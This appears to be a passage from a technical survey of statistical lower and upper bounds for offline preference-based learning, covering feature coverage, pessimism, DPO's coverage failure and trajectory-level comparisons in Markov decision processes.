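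If both responses in a pair come independently from $\mu$, and the rare one has share $1/C$, a fraction $\frac{2}{C}\left(1-\frac1C\right)$ of the pairs contains one of each. Only those pairs help to tell the problems apart. Since $\tanh(\delta/2)\le\delta/2$, the divergence between two datasets of $N$ comparisons is at most $N\delta^2/C$. Setting $\delta=\sqrt{C/N}$ makes it at most 1, and the earlier inequality $\max(L_+,L_-)\ge\frac{\delta}{4}e^{-D}$ then gives every learner a loss of at least

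$$\frac{1}{4e}\sqrt{\frac CN}\ \approx\ 0.092\sqrt{\frac CN}$$

on one of the two problems, provided $N\ge 4C$ so that the rewards stay between 0 and 1. With 10,000 comparisons and $C=100$ the floor is about 0.009, roughly three times the floor derived for the same number of scores.

This calculation compares the rare response with one of nearly equal reward. Comparisons reveal less when the two rewards are far apart. Suppose the rare response is compared only with a response whose reward is lower by about $G$, and the learner must determine whether the gap is $G+\delta$ or $G-\delta$. For small $\delta$, one comparison provides about $2\delta^2\,\sigma(G)\,\sigma(-G)$ of information. The table shows how quickly this falls as $G$ grows.

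| Gap $G$ to the opponent | Share of comparisons the better response wins | Comparisons needed, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 101 |

A good answer and an excellent answer both beat a terrible one almost every time, so comparing each with the terrible one gives little information about which is better. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards of two answers differ by at most 1, and the loss is small, at most about a fifth of the information. The loss matters when rewards have a wide range on the Bradley–Terry scale.

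### Coverage of feature differences

A prompt rarely has few enough responses for a learner to treat each one separately. Zhu and colleagues assume instead that rewards are linear in known features, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and the learner must estimate $\theta$. For a language model they take the features from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. If comparison $i$ sets response $a_i$ against $a_i'$ on prompt $s_i$, only the difference $x_i=\phi(s_i,a_i)-\phi(s_i,a_i')$ enters its outcome. The spread of these differences is

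$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_ix_i^\top.$$

Feature coverage measures the comparator against this spread:

$$\Lambda=\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E_{s}[\phi(s,\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}(s))]-v\big)\Big\|_2 .$$

Here $v$ is a reference vector, which the learner may choose. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. Writing $w$ for the vector in the large brackets,

$$\Lambda=\max_{u}\ \frac{u^\top w}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}}.$$

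The vector $u$ can be read as an error in the estimate of $\theta$. The numerator is how much this error shifts the comparator's estimated value, and the denominator is how much it typically shifts the reward differences that people judged. $\Lambda$ is large when some error would change the comparator's estimated value a lot but barely change the judged differences, which makes the error hard to detect from the data.

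The reference vector $v$ removes a difficulty that arises only with comparisons. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(0,1)$ or its negative, so the data contain no variation in the first feature. If $v$ is zero and the comparator gives the first response, $\Lambda$ is infinite, even though every comparison is between these two responses. With $v=(1,0)$, the vector $w$ becomes $(0,1)$ and $\Lambda=1$. The learner does not need to know the first feature's weight, because that feature adds the same amount to both rewards. Subtracting $v$ from all features does not change the choice of policy. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

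For one prompt with a separate feature for each response, $\Lambda^2$ equals a resistance in an electrical network. Each response is a node, and the share of comparisons between two responses is the conductance of the wire joining them. If $v$ is the feature vector of some reference response, $\Lambda^2$ is the resistance between that response and the comparator's. Suppose 99% of comparisons set response 1 against response 2 and 1% set response 2 against response 3. The resistance between responses 1 and 3 is $1/0.99+1/0.01$, or about 101, so $\Lambda$ is about 10 even though the two are never compared directly. In the example with separate pairs, no wire joins the pairs, so the resistance between them is infinite.

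When pairs are drawn independently from the four-response distribution of the first section and response 1 is the reference, $\Lambda^2$ is about 5.6 for response 2, which has a coverage coefficient $C$ of 10, and about 500 for response 3, which has a $C$ of 1,000. For a rare response, $\Lambda^2$ is about $C/2$ because each comparison shows two responses, so the rare one has two chances to appear.

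### The lower bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a dependence on $\Lambda$. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $N$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, they find features such that every learner, on some problem with feature coverage at most $\Lambda$, has an average loss of at least a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dN}.$$

The proof spreads the two-response problem over $d/3$ equally likely prompts. Each prompt has three responses and an equal share of the comparisons.

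| Response | Comparisons on its prompt | Reward if the prompt's sign is plus | Reward if the sign is minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rare) | a share $2/\Lambda^2$, all against response 3 | $1/d+2\delta$ | $1/d$ |
| 2 (common) | a share $1-2/\Lambda^2$, all against response 3 | $1/d+\delta$ | $1/d+\delta$ |
| 3 | all of them | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt has its own sign, which determines whether the rare response is better or worse than the common one by $\delta$. The possible combinations of signs give $2^{d/3}$ problems. The third response is used only as an opponent in comparisons.

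Two problems that differ in the sign of one prompt produce different data only in that prompt's comparisons of the rare response. There are $\frac{3N}{d}\cdot\frac{2}{\Lambda^2}$ of these. To bound what each one contributes, one can use an inequality that Kim and colleagues prove: if a reward difference is $z$ in one problem and $w$ in the other, the divergence is at most $(z-w)^2/8$. Here the difference changes by $2\delta$, so each comparison contributes at most $\delta^2/2$. The total is

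$$D\ \le\ \frac{3N}{d}\cdot\frac{2}{\Lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{2}=\frac{3N\delta^2}{d\Lambda^2}.$$

Assouad's lemma extends this to all prompts together. The loss on the worst problem is at least the average loss over all sign patterns. In that average, the two-problem argument applies to each prompt separately and gives a loss of at least $\frac\delta4e^{-D}$. The prompts have equal weight, so the same bound holds for the overall loss. Setting $\delta=\Lambda\sqrt{d/(3N)}$ makes $D$ at most 1 and gives a floor of about $0.053\,\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$. With $d=30$, $\Lambda=10$ and 100,000 comparisons, the rare response on each of the ten prompts appears 200 times, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the floor is about 0.009.

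All these problems must satisfy the coverage condition. With $v=0$, the squared coverage is $\Lambda^2/2$ if the rare response is best on every prompt and $\Lambda^2/(\Lambda^2-2)$ if the common response is. Mixed sign patterns lie between these values. When $\Lambda\ge2$, both values are at most $\Lambda^2/2$, so the construction meets the condition with a factor of $\sqrt2$ to spare. At $\Lambda=2$ the data compare the "rare" and the common response equally often, and below that the rare one would be more frequent. The condition $\Lambda\ge2$ plays the same role as $C\ge2$ did for scores. The class also assumes that $\Sigma$ is invertible, whereas the construction has $d/3$ feature coordinates that are zero for every response. This gap is harmless because one can leave those coordinates out when computing $\Lambda$.

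The condition on the sample size does not hold up as well. The proof requires $\delta<1/(6d)$, which keeps the length of $\theta$ at most 1. With the chosen $\delta$ this means

$$N>12\,d^3\Lambda^2,$$

while the theorem states only that $N$ must be at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$. For $d=30$ and $\Lambda=10$, $d\Lambda^2$ is 3,000 and $12d^3\Lambda^2$ is over 32 million. Some of this is slack, since $\theta$ stays short enough when $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and that needs $N$ of order $d^2\Lambda^2$.

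Rescaling the features closes the remaining gap. Multiplying every feature by a number $k$ and dividing $\theta$ by $k$ makes $\theta$ shorter but leaves the rewards, the comparisons and $\Lambda$ unchanged. With $k$ of order $\sqrt d$, the stated sample size is enough. The theorem allows this rescaling because it leaves the choice of features open, but the features' length then grows with $\sqrt d$. For features of length at most 1, the proof establishes the bound only for the much larger datasets.

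### Where the upper and lower bounds part ways

Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism to comparisons by counting as consistent with the data every $\theta$ within a confidence distance of the maximum-likelihood estimate. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the loss exceeds a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/p)}{N}}$$

with probability at most $p$, and the guarantee holds against any comparator with that comparator's own $\Lambda$. The dependence on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $N$ agrees with the lower bound. The factor $1/\gamma$ does not appear there.

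If no feature vector is longer than $L$ and $\theta$ is no longer than $B$, reward differences lie between $-2LB$ and $2LB$, and

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}=\sigma(2LB)\,\sigma(-2LB).$$

The factor $\gamma$ governs the information in the most lopsided comparison possible. The lemma that introduces $\gamma$ has $LB$ in the exponent, but its proof derives $2LB$. With $2LB$, $1/\gamma$ is 4 when all rewards are equal, about 9.5 when $LB=1$, and about 405 when $LB=3$.

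Zhu and colleagues call pessimism optimal up to constant factors, which is true if the range of rewards is treated as a constant. The rewards in their hard problems are close together, which makes each comparison as informative as possible, so their lower bound doesn't cover wide ranges. The calculation for distant opponents partly covers them. If the rare response meets only opponents at a distance $G=2LB$, the floor for large datasets rises by a factor of about $\frac12e^{LB}$, while the upper bound rises like $e^{2LB}$. At $LB=3$ the floor is about 10 times as high as for even matches, and the upper bound about 100 times as high. Lopsided data therefore does carry an exponential penalty, though the upper bound may overstate it.

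Asking people to rank $K$ responses at once does not fundamentally change this. Zhu and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to full rankings by defining $\Sigma$ as an average over all pairs within each ranking. Their bound then has an extra factor of $K^2$, which they think is probably loose. They keep $K$ small because people cannot reliably rank more than a few items. Splitting each ranking into separate pairs, as developers have done in practice, also gives a guarantee, but the estimates are less precise when the dataset is very large.

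### A failure of the algorithm and a failure of the data

Maximum likelihood fails on the four-response problem from the first section. The problem's details show how far feature coverage can differ from response coverage. The features below omit a third coordinate that is zero for every response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,1)$ | −0.9 | $N-1$ with response 2 |
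| 2 | $(1,0)$ | −1 | $N-1$ with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | $(0,0)$ | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | $(0,1)$ | 0.1 | none |

Response 4 is the best but never appears in the data, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. Its feature coverage is still nearly perfect, because the feature difference between responses 4 and 3 is $(0,1)$, the same as between responses 1 and 2, which people compare $N-1$ times. With $v=(0,0)$, $\Lambda^2$ is $N/(N-1)$.

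The maximum-likelihood learner fails because of the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse by 1 but still wins with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. When it wins, the estimate of the first weight comes out positive, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Responses 1 and 2 then look better than 3 and 4, so the learner picks one of them and loses at least 1. The only exceptions are datasets in which response 1 beats response 2 far more often than it should, and these have a probability of about 2% at most. Adding more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 does not help. The proof of the 0.1 floor has a step that needs more than 500 comparisons, but a direct calculation gives a floor of about 0.26 for every $N\ge2$.

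With high probability, the pessimistic learner's lower bound for each response, measured relative to response 3, is below the true reward. The lower bounds for responses 1 and 2 are then at most −0.9 and −1, while the lower bound for response 3 is exactly 0. The learner therefore picks response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. Once it has enough comparisons, it picks response 4.

If the counts are swapped, no algorithm can avoid the failure. Let the data compare responses 2 and 3 $N-1$ times and responses 1 and 2 only once, so that $\Lambda=\sqrt N$ for response 4. Keep the first weight at −1, and let the second be $+1$ in one problem and $-1$ in the other. Response 4 is then the best by 1 in one problem and worse than response 3 by 1 in the other. Only the single comparison between responses 1 and 2 helps distinguish the two problems, and the worse response wins it 27% of the time. Every learner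 therefore loses at least 0.27 on one of the two problems, however large $N$ is. This loss is about as large as the earlier one, which a better rule removes, but reducing it requires more comparisons of responses 1 and 2, or of other pairs that differ in the second feature.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding upper bounds for learned reward functions in general, using datasets with numerical rewards and several responses per prompt. They measure the error in the learner's reward estimates after subtracting each prompt's average, so only differences between responses count, as with comparisons. Let $\eta$ be the root-mean-square of that error, and let $C(\pi)$ be the average over prompts of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the data distribution gives to the policy's response. The pessimistic policy loses at most $2\eta\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)-1}$,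 where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. The greedy policy loses at most $2\eta\sqrt{C_{\max}-1}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the same average computed with the rarest response on each prompt among those that some reward function in the learner's class would rank first.

In the first section's four-response example, the pessimistic guarantee is $6\eta$ if response 2 is best. The greedy guarantee is then about $63\eta$ if the class allows response 3 to rank first, and infinite if it allows response 4 to do so. A class that rules out such rankings protects the greedy learner as well. These guarantees are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the greedy policy does worse on a given problem, but Zhu and colleagues prove by example that it can. Pessimism also has a practical drawback here, because the learner must know $\eta$ and the probabilities in the data distribution.

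Methods that skip the reward model can fail in a further way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy itself to the comparisons. It treats the log of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy as the response's reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), measure a policy by its expected reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove that DPO has no guarantee on this objective unless the reference policy covers every policy.

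In their example a prompt has three responses, and neither the reference policy, which also generates the data, nor the optimal policy ever produces the third. A policy that gives responses 1 and 2 each 90% of their optimal probability fits the data almost perfectly, because its implied rewards for them are off by only about 0.1 times the penalty weight. But the other 10% of its probability goes to response 3, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove the same for a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO).

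The infinite loss comes from the penalty. On expected reward alone, this policy loses at most a tenth of the range of rewards. The result also shows only that such a policy can fit the data almost perfectly, not that DPO training would produce it. It does establish that accuracy on the responses in the data cannot by itself control what the policy does elsewhere.

Song and colleagues state that the usual two-stage procedure, a reward model followed by fine-tuning, needs weaker coverage. The reference policy only has to cover all policies within a certain KL divergence of it, because the procedure measures the penalty on responses that the new policy generates. They call this procedure online, but it collects no new human judgements. The difference is therefore in the algorithm, and the lower bounds for comparison data apply to both methods. Song and colleagues also caution that the coverage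 constant for nearby policies can be exponentially large.

### A bound for every offline preference learner

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues concerns the loss in reward. Kim and colleagues instead require the learner to reproduce a whole target policy, the one that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by an exponential function of the response's reward. It spreads its probability over several responses, so a learner can get the average reward right and still miss the target. Their bound covers every method that uses $N$ pairs drawn independently from the base policy and labelled under the Bradley–Terry model, including DPO and methods with a reward model.

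The base policy in the construction gives one response with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and each of $d$ others with probability $\varepsilon/d$. Each target policy is close to uniform over all $d+1$ responses, with the log-probability of each rare response shifted up or down by a small amount $\tau$, and equally many shifted each way. Kim and colleagues choose a family of these sign patterns that is exponentially large in $d$, in which any two patterns differ in a constant fraction of places. The shifts affect the rewards, and therefore the comparisons, but only comparisons that include a rare response help the learner identify them. The divergence between the datasets of any two targets is at most $N\varepsilon\tau^2$. By Fano's inequality, the learner often picks the wrong pattern as long as this divergence is below a constant times $d$, which allows $\tau$ to be of order $\sqrt{d/(N\varepsilon)}$.

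Each rare response makes up a share $\varepsilon/d$ of the data, so $\tau$ is about one over the square root of the number of times that response appears. The bounds for scores depended on the same uncertainty, $1/\sqrt{n(a)}$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each rare response makes up 0.1% of the data, and a million pairs leave an uncertainty of order 0.03 in the logarithm of each probability.

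Kim and colleagues state the result with a coverage constant $C_*$, the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the target's. In this construction it is of order $d/\varepsilon$. For every learner and some target, the average KL divergence from the target to the learned policy is at least a constant times

$$\min\!\left(\frac{C_*}{N},\ \frac1{d^2}\right),$$

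and the sum of the absolute errors in the parameters is at least of order $d\sqrt{C_*/N}$ until it reaches a constant. The first formula appears not to depend on the dimension for large $N$, but $C_*$ hides a factor of $d$. The base policy's own coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the target's probability of a response and the base policy's, is only about $1/\varepsilon$. In terms of that coefficient the floor is $dC/N$. This is the usual error for estimating $d$ parameters from $N$ observations, multiplied by the coverage coefficient. The cap of $1/d^2$ means that the floor follows $C_*/N$ only once each rare response has appeared on the order of $d^2$ times.

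These results measure distance between parameters by the sum of absolute differences, the norm with $p=1$. (The theorem labels this case $p>1$, but the proof treats $p=1$.) For norms with $p>1$, such as Euclidean distance, the most lopsided base policy within a given distance of a uniform target has one very common response and one very rare one. Only the rare response is hard to learn, and the lower bound on the parameter error becomes $\sqrt{dC_*/N}$. As before, the factor $d$ appears because the rare response's share of the data is about $1/(dC_*)$. The bound is again one over the square root of the number of times that response appears, and for a fixed number of appearances it does not grow with the number of other responses. The dimension matters in the first construction because many responses are equally rare there, and the learner incurs this error on each of them.

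The KL lower bound shrinks like $1/N$ and the reward lower bound of Zhu and colleagues like $1/\sqrt N$, but the two are consistent. The penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective in proportion to the square of the error. A learner that maximises reward alone must choose between two responses, and a wrong choice loses the whole difference between their rewards, which is about $\sqrt{C/N}$ in the hard problems.

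Kim and colleagues contrast their bound with earlier worst-case results, in which a learner that starts from the base policy needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient before it first sees the best response. Those results also apply to learners that collect new judgements, but they do not describe learning after that point. The new bound covers that later stage, but only for learners that never update the policy they sample from. If the pairs come from a different model, that model's coverage of the target replaces the base policy's.

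## What happens when decisions come in sequence and whole trajectories are compared?

The bounds so far treat a response as a single choice. But a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a robot or software agent makes many decisions before anyone judges the outcome. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state $s$, which describes the current situation, and takes an action $a$. The state and action determine the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A contextual bandit is the case $H=1$.

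The data now have to cover situations as well as choices. Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the comparator is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability in the data. The per-step coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{st}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the comparator always reaches a certain state at step 5 and always takes the same action there. If 1% of the trajectories in the data reach that state and 10% of those take the action, the ratio of the comparator's frequency to the data's is 1,000. A dataset can therefore contain many good decisions and still cover a good policy badly, because few of its trajectories reach the states that earlier good decisions lead to.

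### When the learner sees the reward of every step

Rashidinejad and colleagues extend their lower bound to sequences in which every step's reward is visible. Their problems have no fixed end. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so rewards matter for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This effective horizon, 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$, takes the place of $H$. Each of the $N$ data points records one step: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For $S$ states, a coverage coefficient of at most $C$ and $\gamma\ge1/2$, every learner has an average loss, on some problem in the class, of at least a constant times

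$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}\right).$$

The cap $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest total reward possible. With $\gamma=0$ the expression becomes the earlier bound for $S$ prompts.

For $C\ge2$, each hard problem consists of $S/4$ copies of a four-state problem. The process waits in one state and then moves to a decision state with two actions. The ordinary action leads to a good or bad state with probability 1/2 each. The uncertain action leads to the good state with probability $1/2+\delta$ in some copies and $1/2-\delta$ in others. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the bad state gives 0. The process stays in either for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps before it returns to the decision state.

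A wrong choice therefore affects the rewards of many steps and lowers the return by an amount of order $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The long stays also make decisions rare. The comparator spends a share of order $(1-\gamma)/S$ of its time in any one decision state, so the data contain the uncertain action in a given copy about $(1-\gamma)N/(SC)$ times. The learner cannot detect a $\delta$ smaller than one over the square root of that count. Multiplying this threshold by $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives $\sqrt{SC/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$. Of the three powers of the horizon under the root, two come from the loss caused by a mistake and one from the rarity of decisions.

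The table evaluates the bound without its constant for 100 states, $C=10$ and a million data points.

| Effective horizon | Size of the bound | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.085 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 100 | 31 | 31% |

The term $S/((1-\gamma)^2N)$ comes from states that are missing from the data, like the missing prompts in the contextual bandit. In the problems used to prove this term, a wrong guess in a missing state leads to a state that gives no reward and that the policy can never leave. Over an effective horizon, the chance of such a mistake is of order $S/((1-\gamma)N)$, and each mistake loses up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ of reward.

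The pessimistic algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{SC/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$. This requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as much data as the lower bound, or 10,000 times as much for $\gamma=0.99$. They expected a sharper penalty to remove this factor. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), later work has settled the optimal sample size for methods that estimate the transitions. Rashidinejad and colleagues also leave a gap when $C$ is slightly above 1, because their upper bound contains $C$ where the lower bound contains $C-1$. In a bandit, a large penalty on a rare action is enough to make the learner prefer a common one, but in a sequence the choice also depends on estimated values of later states, which complicates the analysis. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture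 that pessimism is still optimal and close the gap for one three-step example.

In all the problems with $C\ge2$, the learner knows the rewards but not where the uncertain action leads. When a language model only writes text, its next state is the old text plus the new token, so nobody has to learn the transitions from data. The horizon factors from unknown transitions apply to agents that use tools or talk to people, because these agents cannot compute how the tools or people will respond.

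### Why coverage is not enough when values must generalise

These bounds grow with $S$, so they are useless for problems with very many states. A learner must then generalise by choosing from a class of candidate functions. Reinforcement learning methods often use such a class to estimate the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. In supervised learning, a class that contains the true function is enough, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the class's size. One might hope that the same condition, together with good coverage, is enough for sequential decisions.

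Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that good data coverage and a class containing the right value functions are not enough for sample-efficient learning. For any number of states $S\ge9$, they construct problems with two actions and a class of only two value functions. The class contains the value function of every policy, and every policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 16. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ data points falls short of the best policy on at least one of the problems by a constant fraction of the largest possible total reward. With $10^{12}$ states, $S^{1/3}$ is 10,000, and because $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size is enough for the whole family. The result settles a conjecture from 2019 and also holds for a fixed horizon of three steps.

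The proof relies on over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy ever reaches. An invented example shows how this extra data can hide what the learner needs. At the start, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. A risky action leads to a random state in a hidden half of a large middle layer, and no policy can reach the other half. Every middle state has one action, which leads to one of three final states. The reward is 3/4 in state X and 1/4 in state Y. In state Z, it is 1 in problem A and 0 in problem B.

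| Middle state | Next state in problem A | Next state in problem B |
|---|---|---|
| In the hidden half | X 75%, Y 25% | X 25%, Y 75% |
| Unreachable | Y 50%, Z 50% | X 50%, Z 50% |

Every middle state has value 5/8 in problem A and 3/8 in problem B, whichever half is hidden, so a class of two value functions, one for each problem, contains the true one. The risky action is better than the safe one by 1/8 in problem A and worse by 1/8 in problem B.

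Each data point records one step, drawn in equal shares from the safe action, the risky action, the middle states and the final states X and Y, with the middle states sampled uniformly. No policy reaches Z, so its reward need not be in the data. Every policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 8. But in both problems, 3/8 of the steps from the middle layer lead to X, 3/8 to Y and 1/4 to Z. The learner can tell the problems apart only if some middle state appears more than once, for example once as the result of the risky action and once as the start of a recorded step. With a million middle states and 1,000 data points, the chance of a useful repeat is about 9%. Until repeats become common, every learner loses about 1/16 on one of the two problems.

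If the data in this example contained whole episodes, the learner could average the rewards that followed the risky action, and a few dozen episodes would be enough. The example also depends on the unreachable states, because without them every middle state in the data would lead to X and Y in the proportions that determine the risky action's value.

Foster and colleagues ask whether the difficulty disappears when the data come from running actual policies, which cannot visit unreachable states. They prove a weaker lower bound for this case. The number of data points must be at least of order

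$$\min\!\left(\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $C\ge64$ bounds the coverage coefficient of every policy. Here the data put a lot of weight on states that policies can reach only with low probability at other steps. For $C=64$ the middle term is only 4, so the bound is weak unless $C$ is several hundred. At $C=640$ the term is about a million.

Stronger conditions on the class avoid both results. The usual one, called completeness, requires that if we take any function in the class, use it to value the next state and add the immediate reward, the resulting function is also in the class. Under completeness and all-policy coverage, known algorithms need a number of data points that is polynomial in $C$ and the horizon and does not depend on $S$. However, adding a single function to a class can make it incomplete. A bigger neural network can represent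 more functions, but that does not make it more likely to satisfy completeness.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

When people compare complete responses or episodes, the learner sees no reward for any single step. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) analyse this setting in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each data point contains two trajectories and records which one a person preferred. The probability of preferring one depends on the difference between their total rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The reward may be any function of the whole trajectory.

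They measure coverage by whole trajectories. If $d(\tau)$ is the probability that the comparator produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu(\tau)$ is its probability in the data, the per-trajectory coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_\tau\frac{d(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the original coverage coefficient with each trajectory treated as one arm of a bandit. Their pessimistic learner loses at most about $\kappa\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}\log M/N}$, where $M$ measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. A coefficient that depends on this class can replace $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ and may be much smaller. The factor $\kappa$ corresponds to the factor for lopsided comparisons in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. For the sigmoid, it also grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, and it is almost 500 million if each of 20 steps can contribute a reward between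 0 and 1.

The per-trajectory coefficient can be far larger than the per-step one. Suppose a problem has one state and the comparator always takes action 1. If action 1 appears in the data with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently, then $C_{\mathrm{st}}=C$, while the comparator's trajectory has probability $C^{-H}$ in the data, so $C_{\mathrm{tr}}=C^H$. For $C=2$ and $H=20$ this is 1,048,576. Zhan and colleagues state the same relation in a proposition. In the example in their proof, the data cover each of the comparator's actions but never contain its complete trajectory, so $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite.

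Their main negative result uses data of this kind, from an episode with one state and two actions in which only the last two decisions affect the reward. The data contain just two trajectories, and there are two possible reward functions.

| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total reward in problem A | Total reward in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | $1-1/C$ | 1 | 1 |
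| 2, 1 | $1/C$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each use of action 1 earns 1 in problem A, and each use of action 2 earns 1 in problem B. Both trajectories in the data have a total reward of 1 in both problems, so every comparison is a fair coin toss and gives no information about which problem is the real one. If a policy takes action 1 with probability $p$ at the second-to-last step and $q$ at the last, it loses $2-p-q$ in problem A and $p+q$ in problem B. These losses add up to 2, so every learner loses at least 1, half the largest possible total reward, on one of the problems. Zhan and colleagues use a general inequality that gives a lower bound of 1/2. Neither bound depends on the number of comparisons.

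For $C\ge2$, the best policy has a per-step coefficient of at most $C$ in both problems. At $C=2$, each action makes up half the data at each of the last two steps, so no policy has a per-step coefficient above 2. For $C$ between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues add a second, easy state and let the hard one occur with probability $C-1$, which scales the loss down by that factor. They state that, in general, the average loss is at least a constant times $\min(C-1,1)$ for any $H\ge2$.

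Replacing comparisons with exact scores would not help, because a person who scored each whole trajectory would give 1 every time. The problem comes from judging only totals, since rewards for each step would reveal the answer after a single episode. In terms of feature coverage, people only ever judge the difference between "1, 2" and "2, 1". Raising the reward of action 1 by the same amount at both steps does not change the difference in total reward between these trajectories, so the change cannot be detected from the data, and $\Lambda$ is infinite for the best policy in each problem.

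Zhan and colleagues also show that a finite per-trajectory coefficient affects the loss. Their construction is the earlier two-response problem with whole trajectories as the responses. The rare response is a trajectory of all 1s and the common one a trajectory of all 2s. The loss is at least a constant times

$$\min\!\left(C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{N}}\right).$$

For large $N$, the upper bound has the same dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $N$. Zhan and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage cannot replace per-trajectory coverage without further assumptions. The two constructions leave open whether a dataset with $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$ and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ of about a million requires millions of comparisons, because both coefficients equal $C$ in this last construction and the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite in the one with constant loss.

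Unknown transitions are less of a problem. When the learner must also estimate them, the extra term in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee requires only per-step coverage, because the data record each transition separately.

They also study comparisons of single actions, assuming that a person judges each action by the total reward that would follow if all later decisions were optimal. Such comparisons would quickly settle the example with two trajectories, since the better action at each step would win about 73% of the time. Under this model, the loss can fall as fast as $1/N$ when the best action is better than the others by a fixed margin. The loss also depends on how much a single action can change the total reward, which can be much less than the range of total rewards. The data must include the states that the optimal policy visits and, in those states, comparisons that involve every action.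 The assumption about people is strong, because someone who compares two possible next moves has to foresee the best continuation of each.

### Guarantees under per-step coverage

Ren and Xie reach a more favourable conclusion. In their setting the learner receives one noisy score for each trajectory, whose average is the sum of unseen per-step rewards between 0 and 1. Their pessimistic algorithm fits per-step rewards to these totals and estimates action values from them. Assuming that the class of value functions is complete, they prove a loss of order

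$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{st}}}{n}}$$

for $n$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. The per-trajectory coefficient does not appear at all. They extend the guarantee to Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories, with the same dependence on $H$, $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ and $n$, apart from constants that describe how informative comparisons are when totals range from 0 to $H$. They treat the comparison model as fixed. Since lopsided comparisons carry little information, these constants probably grow fast with the horizon unless people become less sensitive to a given difference in reward as trajectories get longer.

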